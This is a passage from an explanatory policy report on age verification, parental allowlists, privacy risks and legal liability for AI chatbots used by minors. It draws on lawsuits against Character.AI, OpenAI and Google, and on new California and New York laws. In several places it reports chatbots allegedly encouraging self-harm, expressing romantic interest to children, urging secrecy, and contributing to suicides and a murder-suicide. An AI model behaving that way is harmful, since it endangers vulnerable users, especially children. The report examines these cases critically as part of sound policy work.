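One law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought all the Character.AI cases described here, which adds to the selection bias. The firm has a financial interest in the outcome and good reason to choose families who had taken precautions, since careful parents make stronger plaintiffs. The cases therefore likely underrepresent children whose parents never set up any controls, who are probably much more common. For these children, the allowlist's main weakness would be that their parents had not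 turned it on.

All but one of the children used Character.AI, at a time when its rules and ratings were unusually lax. A companion app whose makers learned from Character.AI's troubles might fail in other ways. ChatGPT has far more young users but accounts for only one case in the table, so the table probably overrepresents companion apps relative to general-purpose chatbots.

Courts may never establish what happened in some of these cases, because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Keeping a child away from the chatbot also might not have prevented the harm. J.F. had been struggling at school before he found Character.AI, and suicide rarely has a single cause. A child who couldn't open one chatbot might have found another, or might have told a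 friend.

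## Privacy, and who is shut out

A stronger age check on Character.AI might or might not have protected Sewell Setzer, but every adult user would have had to go through it too. An allowlist on his devices would not have affected those adults, but his parents would have seen each app and website he asked to open. Age checks and allowlists reduce privacy for different people, and they also shut out different people by mistake.

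### Where the data goes

| Method | Data | Who holds it | For how long | Do adults take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID check | Photo of a document, usually with a selfie | The service or a checking company | Seconds to days, depending on the company | All of them |
| Face estimate | Selfie or short video | A checking company, or only the user's device | Companies usually promise to delete it at once | All of them, and the young-looking need a second check |
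| Inference | Messages, habits and account history | The service | Often as long as the account exists | The service analyses everyone, but only misjudged adults have to act |
| Age signal | Age or birth date entered at setup | The maker of the operating system, which sends apps a bracket | Often as long as the account exists | Yes, once, under California's law |
| Allowlist | Apps and sites the child asks for | The parent, and often the maker of the control | Varies by product | Only the parent |

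An identity document is the most revealing evidence because it contains far more than an age. Suppose ChatGPT's software mistakes the 14-year-old's father for a teenager, and he proves his age with his driving licence. The licence shows his name and address as well as his birth date. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for age checks, according to Gioino's *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (2026). In a live check like this, the checking company typically also learns which service he wants to use. Lueks and colleagues consider that leak nearly impossible to avoid, so they advise against live checks.

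It is hard to find out how long a company keeps the document. The chat platform Discord tried Persona for less than a month in early 2026. On a page it has since deleted, Discord told British users that Persona would store their information for up to seven days. Discord also said that its vendors deleted documents immediately in most cases, and Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino the same. Song may well be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and users can't check it.

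In *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, Liu and Scheffler (2026) count 25 US states with active age-check laws for pornography. Eighteen forbid keeping personal information after the check, and five forbid keeping it at any time. Virginia's law has no privacy rule. These laws cover sexual material, so they generally wouldn't protect a licence that a father sends to a homework chatbot to prove his age.

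A face estimate reveals less, particularly if the software runs on the user's phone and sends the service only a result. If the selfie leaves the phone, the user has to trust whoever receives it. Lueks and colleagues reject the industry's description of these checks as privacy-friendly, because nobody can change their face after a leak.

Inferring age from a user's activity requires no new document, but it gives a company a reason to keep more of what users write. In a 2024 study, 16% of Australian adults felt comfortable with software that tracked their online activity to guess their age, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice print and about two-thirds for showing an ID card. Lueks and colleagues accept inference when the service uses its own data, since no other company learns anything. A chatbot company already has the conversations, so the added risk comes mostly from keeping them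 longer and studying them more closely.

### Proving only "over 18"

The father could avoid most of these risks if he could prove that he was over 18 and nothing else. Cryptographers worked out practical ways to do this in the early 2000s. One version has three steps:

1. A body that already knows his birth date, such as a government agency or his bank, puts a digitally signed credential in a wallet app on his phone.
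2. When the chatbot asks for proof of age, the wallet computes a proof that it holds a validly signed credential and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago.
3. The chatbot checks the proof against the issuer's public key, without ever receiving the credential.

The second step uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a way to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. The friend hides the balls behind his back, where he may swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, with a chance of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. The wallet does something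 similar with arithmetic to prove that it holds a valid credential, and a wallet without one would almost certainly fail.

Lueks and colleagues want credentials to have three properties. *Selective disclosure* means the credential shows the chatbot that a user is over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. *Issuer unlinkability* means the bank can't find out where its customer used the credential. *Verifier unlinkability* means the chatbot can't use the proofs to recognise a returning user.

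Some recent schemes use a simpler design, in which the issuer gives each user a batch of single-use tokens. Each token works like a numbered voucher showing that its holder is over 18. A site can't link two visits, because the numbers differ. But the issuer may know who received each number, so it could identify the user if the site passed the number back. These tokens have the first and third properties but lack the second.

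Deployment is still limited. The European Union's digital identity rules require all three properties, but a smaller wallet that five member states were piloting in March 2026 doesn't guarantee unlinkability. France and Italy require at least one "double anonymity" option for pornography sites, meant to stop any single party from connecting a person's identity with the site. In 2025 Google published a system that builds the proof directly from the digital data in a modern passport or ID card, but Lueks and colleagues describe it as highly complex and not yet vetted by other cryptographers. In Britain, Ofcom's data showed that few people use even ordinary reusable proofs.

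These proofs also hide less about a user on a chatbot than on a pornography site. The father's ChatGPT account has his email address, perhaps his payment card and months of conversation, so OpenAI may already know who he is. With the proof, he still wouldn't have to send a copy of his licence that hackers could steal, and his bank wouldn't learn that he uses a chatbot.

Strong privacy also makes cheating harder to spot. If a site can't link one proof to another, it can't detect that a single adult's wallet is supplying proofs for 50 teenagers. Designers can tie a credential to one phone or one face, but Lavermicocca and colleagues warn that this can make users identifiable again.

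### Documents that leaked

In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor called 5CA. According to Gioino, the hackers accessed the government IDs of more than 70,000 people who had complied with Discord's age rules. Discord said the breach affected only users who had contacted its customer support or safety teams. A company that deletes documents after its automatic checks can therefore still accumulate them through its support desk. Adults whom the software wrongly flags are the most exposed, because they have to appeal.

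A much larger breach came from in-person ID checks. IDScan, an American company, lets venues, car-rental firms and cannabis shops scan customers' licences, and it stores the scans on its own servers. Smalley's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (2026) reports that the company posted a notice of the breach on a page that it told search engines not to list. IDScan later estimated that hackers had taken at least 13 to 15 million licences, according to Whittaker's *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (2026). The true number could be anywhere between that estimate and the 153 million scans the hackers offered, because criminals have a reason to exaggerate what they are selling and IDScan's figure is a minimum from an unfinished investigation.

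IDScan's breach shows how much data a company can lose if it keeps scans that its customers needed only for a moment, though it doesn't show how often online age checkers lose data. In November, six members of Congress wrote to IDScan, Persona and three other companies about their data practices. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, also describes a study of more than two dozen vendors of ID-checking kiosks, many of which published nothing about how long they keep images and often left that decision to their customers.

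Researchers have also raised concerns about what the checking companies do with the data they receive. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on an open server. The files listed 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Song replied that the files were ordinary website code and that clients choose which checks they need. That is plausible, since an employer screening staff needs more checks than a social network verifying ages. The files are evidence of what Persona can do, but not of which checks it ran on people who only wanted to prove their age.

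Lavermicocca and colleagues cite more damaging evidence about other providers. Investigators found that some systems on European pornography sites sent selfie videos to outside servers, and that some of the businesses involved shared corporate control with pornography sites. Some providers that advertised their privacy had put other companies' trackers and advertising identifiers in their apps.

A stolen licence does more harm when it is linked to intimate information. In 2015 hackers exposed the sexual preferences and relationship status of roughly 36 million users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Chatbot logs can be just as private, and a leak would be much more harmful if the logs were linked to verified names.

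### The sale of Character.AI's records

A company can also sell its records. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including users' chat histories, up for auction. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the records include internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave users it had flagged.

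Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the terms, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information "for monetary consideration". The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

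Character.AI replied on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A company called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI denied that it was selling to a data buyer, saying the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their accounts and chats. It also said the buyer would not receive under-18 accounts or their data. A bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

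Excluding minors' accounts from the sale answers the most serious objection, if Character.AI knows which accounts belong to minors. A child like B.R., the nine-year-old who probably gave a false age, would count as an adult, and her conversations would go to the buyer. If one in five of the company's American minors had done the same, the 2.1 million registered minors would be the other four-fifths, and the sale would include about 525,000 children's accounts. The announcement doesn't cover what will happen to the records the buyer doesn't get. Better age checks would have protected more children here, but the company or its contractors would also have had to keep adults' documents or selfies safe.

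### What an allowlist reveals about a child

An allowlist collects nothing from adults who aren't parents. The child loses privacy, because a parent sees what she is interested in whenever she requests something new. If a 16-year-old asks to open a site about contraception, her father learns of it even if he approves. She may decide not to ask, in which case the allowlist keeps her from getting help even though nobody refused it.

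Lueks and colleagues rate parental controls as having low side effects and rank them first among the methods they recommend, ahead of on-device checks and digital wallets. That ranking makes sense if the concern is data reaching companies, but they give little weight to the privacy children lose to their parents, except in the case of LGBTQ+ teenagers.

The list's operator may also learn a great deal about a child, depending on how the device checks the list. If the phone downloads the whole list and checks each app or site locally, the operator learns nothing about the child. If the phone instead sends each query to the operator's server, the operator gets a record of what the child tried to open and when. A law that required certified lists could also require local checking. Phones would still need regular updates to reflect expired certificates, but they could all download the same update.

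Children's requests to parents are harder to keep private, because a parent has to know what a service is to approve it. A service already on the certified list needs no request, so each useful service the certifier approves in advance is one less that a teenager has to ask her parents about. If activity reports leave out visits to helplines, they should leave out visits to health sites too. Otherwise, a parent could learn from the report that she had opened a contraception site.

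### Adults whom age checks turn away

Some adults can't provide the evidence needed for an age check. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults, and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds, have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are more likely to have trouble. Others don't have a phone with a camera or struggle with another technical step.

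A face estimate helps many of these people because it needs no document. An adult is usually shut out only if the software estimates her age as too low and she has no second proof. With the errors assumed for the earlier table and a pass mark of 25, about 98% of 20-year-olds would need a second check. If 11% of each age group had no ID and the service offered no other method, about 11% of 20-year-olds and about 0.2% of 30-year-olds would be shut out. The real figure for 20-year-olds may well be higher, as young adults seem less likely to have ID than older ones.

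The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Lueks and colleagues cite research in which some face-estimation models were less accurate for women and people of colour, and the software can also misjudge the ages of people with facial differences. If it judged one group to be three years younger than they are, on average, and the pass mark was 25, the share of that group's 28-year-olds who needed a second check, such as showing a passport, would rise from about 12% to 50%. The service could still report a low average error across all its users.

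Many adults could pass an age check but would rather not take one. In a 2025 British poll, 37% said they would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating app, although large majorities supported age checks in principle. People don't always do what they tell pollsters they would, and British users have completed millions of age checks since the law took effect. Still, an adult who stays away from a chatbot because she doesn't want to send her passport has lost access to a lawful service.

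Good credentials could reduce these losses but create a new inequality. Citizens with a government wallet could prove their age privately, while a visitor might have to upload a passport and a migrant without documents might be unable to get access.

### Teenagers cut off from useful services

Schools have the longest experience of using blocking software on large numbers of children. Since 2000, federal law has required American schools that accept certain internet subsidies to filter obscene images. In 2002 a team led by Caroline Richardson published a test of seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Moving from the least to the most restrictive settings raised the share of pornography sites blocked from 87% to 91%, and the share of health sites blocked from 1.4% to 24%.

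Stricter settings thus added four percentage points of protection but blocked almost a quarter of the health information. Even at the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked about one in ten of the health sites found in searches on subjects such as condoms and safe sex. The study is old and covers websites, but the problem has continued. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by The Markup, a news site, which found schools blocking relevant information.

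Those filters were blocklists. An allowlist starts by blocking all health sites, so the loss depends on how many its maintainers add back. It also blocks untested chatbots. Many teenagers use chatbots to look for information, so a certifier that took a year to approve a good one would deprive them of a useful source in the meantime. A dangerous chatbot that got onto the list is much more likely to lead to lawsuits or news stories than a useful one that was left off.

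Age checks can also shut out teenagers, but usually only from a particular service or feature. A 17-year-old whom ChatGPT correctly identifies as a minor can still use the teenage version. If a companion service bans minors, she loses access to only that service. If a state barred minors from all chatbots, an accurate age check would shut her out more completely than most allowlists, because her parents couldn't approve an exception.

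A single allowlist can't serve a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old well. A 17-year-old who asks about contraception should get an accurate answer, but a certifier might reasonably fail a chatbot that gave a 9-year-old the same detail. The 17-year-old may also be applying for jobs, learning to program or looking for university courses, on sites that nobody would think to put on a children's list. If the list is strict enough to protect the 9-year-old, the 17-year-old's parents will probably switch it off.

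Separate lists for different ages would solve much of this, and Utah's three age brackets for minors would do as a starting point. A certifier that wanted 30,000 clean conversations for each bracket would need 90,000. Siblings who share a tablet would still share one list unless they had separate accounts.

For 16- and 17-year-olds, a short blocklist of companion chatbots may be better than any allowlist, even though it would miss new apps. They lose all these protections at 18, so a year of choosing for themselves while a parent is nearby is probably useful.

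### How the Supreme Court weighed the burden on adults

In 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material that was harmful to them. A site could defend itself by showing that it had asked for a credit card or other proof of age. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep the law blocked while the case continued.

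Writing for the majority in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, Justice Anthony Kennedy applied strict scrutiny to the Child Online Protection Act, as Judge Pitman later did to Texas's app-store law. He reasoned that filters might be less restrictive and more effective. Parents could install them on their children's computers, while adults without children could see whatever they liked without identifying themselves. Filters could also block foreign sites, which an American law would struggle to reach. The Act never took effect.

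Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that filters were no alternative, since Congress had acted because existing filters weren't enough. He said they cost money, worked imperfectly and depended on parents to install them. Later evidence on families largely supports him, since many parents leave the controls off. Britain's experience with sites that ignore its rules suggests that Kennedy's point about foreign sites has also held up.

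The Court reached a different result in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), where it voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny. Liu and Scheffler explain that a law passes this test if the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the law, and if the law doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

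Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined Kennedy's majority in 2004, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that because states may keep such material from minors, they may also check who is a minor, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The majority considered the 1998 law different because it banned the speech and allowed age checks only as a defence. Under the looser test, Texas didn't have to prove that filters would work less well.

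Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, though she allowed that the Texas law might survive it. She rejected the comparison with showing ID at the door of a club, because a website might sell the information or lose it to hackers. Since the IDScan breach, the comparison looks weaker for another reason, because some venues now keep copies of IDs too.

Liu and Scheffler argue that judges and engineers need a clearer idea of what counts as adequate tailoring. They suggest weighing how reliably a check catches minors, how well it protects data, how convenient it is for businesses, and how convenient it is for users. A law that demands government ID catches minors reliably but protects data badly. Sixteen of the 25 state laws explicitly accept physical ID, usually along with other methods, and many contain little about more private ones.

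### What remains unsettled for chatbots

*Paxton* concerned sexual material that minors have no constitutional right to see. Most chatbot output, such as help with an essay or advice about a quarrel, is not that kind of material. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that a state can't restrict speech to children merely because it considers the ideas unsuitable. After *Paxton*, a law requiring proof of age for sexual role-play would therefore be much easier to defend than one requiring it for every conversation with ChatGPT. Only the broader law would reliably cover conversations about suicide, so legislators worried about suicide have a harder task.

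If a court applied strict scrutiny to a broad chatbot law, the state would have to show under *Ashcroft* that controls on children's devices wouldn't work as well. The low use of parental controls would help the state's case. Opponents could answer that the state should first try turning the controls on by default, which nobody has tested on a large scale.

It is also unclear whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's lawsuit, declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because the companies agreed to settle, an appeals court may never review it. Even if the replies aren't speech, adults could argue that a law burdens their own right to write to a chatbot anonymously.

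An allowlist that a parent chooses raises none of these constitutional questions, because the government isn't restricting anyone. If a state required the list by default on children's devices, it would place a small burden on adults. They would have to answer a question about their age when setting up a new phone, to establish that they weren't children.

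## Who is liable when protection fails

Suppose a 13-year-old girl spends three months talking to a companion chatbot that she should not have been able to use, and then seriously injures herself. The certifier may have approved the chatbot for her allowlist after careless testing, or the app store may have given it a low age rating. Her phone may have reported the wrong age, or a face scan may have estimated her age as 19. Her father may have approved the app without reading the request.

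The chatbot's maker is the easiest party to sue. Several states have passed laws on how chatbot companies must treat minors, and families can also use older rules on dangerous products. The other five parties have more protection from lawsuits, and legislators gave them some of it deliberately.

### What the new chatbot laws require

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that the newest laws in California and New York are the most comprehensive.

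| | California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | 1 January 2027 |
| Age rule | Determine every user's age, or protect everyone as a child | Check that a user is an adult before offering any of 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |
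| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and families over some duties | The attorney general |

**California.** Adam's Law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law covers a chatbot if it can sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs, whatever its maker designed it for. Few companies are likely to apply the child protections to everyone, because adults would then start with a two-hour daily limit and a chatbot that didn't remember earlier conversations.

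Most companies will therefore have to determine ages. In an app, they can rely on the age bracket the phone sends under California's age-signal law, even though that may be only what somebody typed at setup. On a website, which gets no such signal, a company must have "reasonably determined" that the user isn't a minor, and under the attorney general's proposed rules a typed birth date wouldn't be enough. So a 13-year-old who set up her phone as an adult's could get the adult chatbot through the app, while the same company would have to check her age more reliably on its website.

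Companies that admit children must have a protocol for suicidal users, give parents controls and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest or telling a child to hide that they use it. If a breach of these duties harms a child, the family can sue for damages. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits claims for emotional harm to serious distress. A single harmful reply wouldn't necessarily break the law, because the company only has to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

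But families can't use Adam's Law to sue over a failed age check, because it lets them sue only over the duties of companies that admit children. If the chatbot in the example officially bans minors, the girl's family probably has no claim under the Act, and a prosecutor could seek at most $5,000 over her case if the company was negligent. A company can therefore reduce its liability to families by announcing a ban, even if many children get past it.

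The family would still have other claims. Adam's Law leaves remedies under other laws in place, and breaking a safety statute is often evidence of negligence in an ordinary injury suit. California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, requires every companion chatbot to have a suicide protocol. An injured user can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The signed version of Adam's Law omits the punitive damages listed in the draft that the committee analysed.

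In January 2027, Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors, such as the duty to take measures against sexually explicit content. Its replacements don't start until July, which seems to leave a six-month gap. Unless another law fills it, California will have weaker rules for known minors during that time than it has now.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) restricts chatbot features such as flattery, claims to feel human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. A company may offer these features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. Until the attorney general issues rules, the company may use any reasonable method that guards against evasion. An age typed in by the user counts only if the user says they are a minor. Companies must offer at least one method that doesn't require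 a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

The exemptions for research and technical help apply only to chatbots that can't respond on other topics, so the law seems to cover ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that no court or regulator has settled the question. Gluck thinks the wording makes it hard to tell ordinary conversation from a violation. One of the 12 categories is output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. Read literally, it could cover a chatbot that tells a 13-year-old, "I think you should talk to your mother."

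An earlier version of the bill let users sue and win punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that this would create "unquantifiable litigation risk", and only the attorney general can enforce the signed version. The attorney general can also ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The statute doesn't define how to count violations, so fines are hard to predict. If 2,000 minors got past a check and each counted once, the maximum would be $50 million.

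The British government plans to ban romantic companion chatbots for under-18s and to require other chatbots to verify that a user is over 18 before turning on sexually explicit features, according to *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS. As CMS describes them, the plans don't include a right for families to sue. CMS also reports that after Character.AI barred minors, smaller developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised on social media. Such companies are cheap to start and easy to close, so fines may not deter them much.

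Congress hasn't enacted the GUARD Act's age checks or the SAFE KIDS Act's audits. In October, the Associated Press reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Whether a chatbot is a product

A family that sues for negligence has to prove that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, it has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. That is usually easier, but a court must first accept that the chatbot is a product.

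In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI argued that software can't be a product. The court rejected that argument on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The claims went forward against the company, its two founders and Google, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supported Garcia's case. In July 2025 the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early (National Law Review gives the citation).

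The judge, Anne Conway, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, groups the ruling with decisions on addictive social media, in which courts also looked at how a service was designed and what it did.

Her distinction helps families who complain that a safeguard was missing or broken. Whether an app checks ages or alerts a parent is a design choice that stays the same from one conversation to the next. In May 2026, Google responded to a father who blames the company for his son's suicide by arguing that a chatbot's changing replies aren't suitable targets for product-liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). That argument is much weaker against a claim that an app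 never checked who was using it.

Other judges don't have to follow Conway, and the settlement agreed in January 2026 makes an appeal unlikely. The next important decisions may come from California, where a judge ordered a group of suits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's, to be handled together (Murphy, 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

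In April, a federal judge also refused to dismiss a suit that blames ChatGPT for a man killing his mother and himself. The ruling was procedural. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because OpenAI had pointed to the family's parallel case in state court.

Since January 2026, defendants in California haven't been able to escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. They can still dispute causation in other ways. A company whose age check failed to stop a girl could argue that a working one would have made no difference, because she could have used a friend's account. To answer that, her lawyers would need evidence of how she got in and what else she tried.

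Adam's Law should help preserve some of that evidence. From July 2027, a company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot's conversations must keep the relevant records for at least three years and notify a parent if practicable. But this duty also applies only to companies that let children use their chatbots.

### Age signals and liability shields

A company that doesn't know its user is 13 has a better defence than one that does. California's age-signal law removes much of that defence, because a developer that receives a signal counts as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age bracket. If a father entered his daughter's real birth date and her phone sent "13 to 15", the chatbot's developer can't claim it thought she was an adult.

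Suppose the girl uses her mother's old phone, which is still registered to an adult and so sends the adult bracket. Under the same rule, the chatbot company may rely on that bracket unless it has clear evidence that the bracket is wrong, such as messages in which she gives her age. California also protects the maker of the operating system from liability for a wrong signal if it made a good-faith effort to comply. If she never mentions her age, the law on age signals may hold neither company responsible.

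Utah's app-store law, as passed in 2025, protects a developer that relied in good faith on the store's age data and its notice of parental consent. The protection covers only violations of that law, so a family could still bring an ordinary claim that the chatbot was dangerously designed. California's protection for operating system providers is broader because it covers any liability for a wrong age signal.

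New York's law contains a similar protection for chatbot companies, though it isn't labelled as one. It defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the company actually knows to be under 18. If a company used a permitted face scan that estimated a minor's age as 19, it probably hasn't broken the law, because it ran the check and didn't know the user's real age. This gives companies a strong reason to run a check, but a weaker reason to choose the one that misses the fewest children.

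Legislators could close part of this gap with a broader test of knowledge. Legislation from the Illinois General Assembly on online platforms and devices counts a user as a minor if the platform "should have known" from the circumstances that the user was one. Under that test, a chatbot company couldn't ignore months of messages about eighth-grade homework just because the user had passed a scan. But companies might then read conversations more closely to avoid missing such clues.

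### Stores, age checkers and parents

In many American states, a family can sue both the manufacturer of a defective toy and the shop that sold it. App stores are better protected because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally keeps online services from being liable for what other people publish through them. In September 2026, a California federal judge used it to dismiss a claim that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe while scam apps flourished there, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

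A family suing Apple over an app's age rating would face the same defence. The family could reply that the rating is Apple's own statement, not the developer's, because Apple assigns it, although Apple bases it on the developer's answers. This argument is plausible but weaker than a claim against the company whose chatbot wrote the messages.

A company that sells age checks has a contract with the chatbot company but not with the child. The child's family could try to sue the age-check company for negligence, but suing the chatbot company would be simpler, and the chatbot company could then recover money from the age-check company. New York voids contract terms that shift liability for a violation to someone in exchange for using the chatbot, so a chatbot company couldn't use its terms of service to make parents pay. That rule doesn't seem to affect contracts between a chatbot company and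 an age-check company.

Defendants will also blame the parents. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI noted that its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. A jury may reduce a parent's own damages if it finds that the parent was careless, for example by ignoring repeated warnings. In most states, though, a parent's carelessness doesn't reduce what the child can recover for her own injuries.

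An allowlist makes liability harder to assign because it depends on a parent's approval. A parent who accepted an app after reading that a certifier had approved it for 13-year-olds was not careless. A law that treated the parent's approval as acceptance of the risk would put the loss on the person with the least information.

### Whether a certificate should protect the company

A certificate could protect a chatbot company from lawsuits, reduce its penalties or have no legal effect. The choice affects how much the company spends on safety. Suppose that each year, a $2 million fix would prevent two injuries that would each cost the company $5 million in damages. Without legal protection, the fix would save $10 million in damages, so it would be worth making. If a certificate blocked every lawsuit, the fix would save nothing in damages, and the company might make it only if the certifier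 insisted. If the certificate halved damages, the fix would still save $5 million, more than it costs.

If certification fully shields a company from liability, safety depends almost entirely on the certifier's standard. This would be risky for chatbots because tests can miss rare failures and the product keeps changing. A partial shield is less risky, provided the company loses it for hiding known problems or changing the chatbot without retesting it.

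A liability shield might also encourage companies to do things that the government can't easily require. Pedro (2025), in *If You Love Something, Let It Go*, a student article in a law journal, proposes immunity modelled on Section 230 for services that choose to check ages and restrict minors. Pedro's main reason is that a voluntary scheme would be easier to defend under the Constitution. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age rules for social media for the time being, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. But if immunity required only that a company run a check, children who got past a bad check would lose their legal remedy, so the scheme would need a minimum standard of accuracy.

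#### How toy testing works without a shield

Companies will pay for certification that doesn't protect them from lawsuits, as the American toy industry does. After recalls of millions of toys in 2007, many for lead paint, Congress required independent laboratories to test children's products. The manufacturer or importer pays the laboratory, issues the certificate itself and must test again after a material change. Under federal law, complying with safety rules doesn't relieve anyone of liability under state law. Companies still buy the tests because they can't legally sell the toys without them.

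A chatbot company would have a similar reason to seek certification if it needed a place on the allowlist to reach children's phones, so no legal shield would be necessary. Adam's Law also relies on compulsion. It requires audits but gives companies that pass no protection from lawsuits. The first audits aren't due until 2029, and until 2032 the requirement applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most makers of companion apps during that period.

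The case for keeping lawsuits available is stronger for chatbots than for toys, because a certificate gives less assurance about a chatbot. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint, and the amount won't increase later. But a chatbot that passed every test may still respond badly to a child who phrases something in an unexpected way.

The certifier needs some protection from liability. Suppose it charges $300,000 to test a chatbot, and each approval carries a 2% chance of a $20 million judgment. The expected cost of judgments is $400,000 per approval, so the certifier would lose money on average. If limiting its liability to careless work cut that chance to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to $40,000.

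Courts have already taken roughly this approach to seals of approval. In 1969 a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal. The publisher could be liable for endorsing the shoes carelessly, but it did not face the strict liability for defects that a manufacturer could face. On that reasoning, a certifier could owe the girl's family a great deal if it approved her chatbot without running the suicide tests, but would owe nothing if it tested the chatbot thoroughly and missed a rare failure.

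Companies might also avoid rigorous certifiers because an honest report is a written record of a chatbot's faults, which the family's lawyers would want to see. Adam's Law keeps reports submitted to the attorney general confidential, although the attorney general can use them in enforcement. Confidentiality should make companies more candid with auditors, but parents will see only a high-level summary.

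### Where the main responsibility should lie

Winecoff and Cooper (2026) argue in *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, that developers should stay legally responsible for protecting minors. Their argument concerns laws that require safer settings for minors rather than outright bans. They compare a developer to a restaurant, which is responsible for safe food even though it buys ingredients from others. The restaurant manages its suppliers through contracts, audits and insurance, and a developer could do the same with an age-check company.

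The argument fits general-purpose chatbots well. Apple can block ChatGPT or allow it, but only OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers a 13-year-old who says she wants to die. Winecoff and Cooper propose that phone operating systems only send privacy-protecting age signals to apps, which would be legally required to use them. They also warn that requiring a single source of age information would weaken the incentive to develop better age checks. To spare small firms, lawmakers could apply these duties only to services with many users or the greatest risks. Companion apps would have to count among the riskiest, or the children who use them would lose protection.

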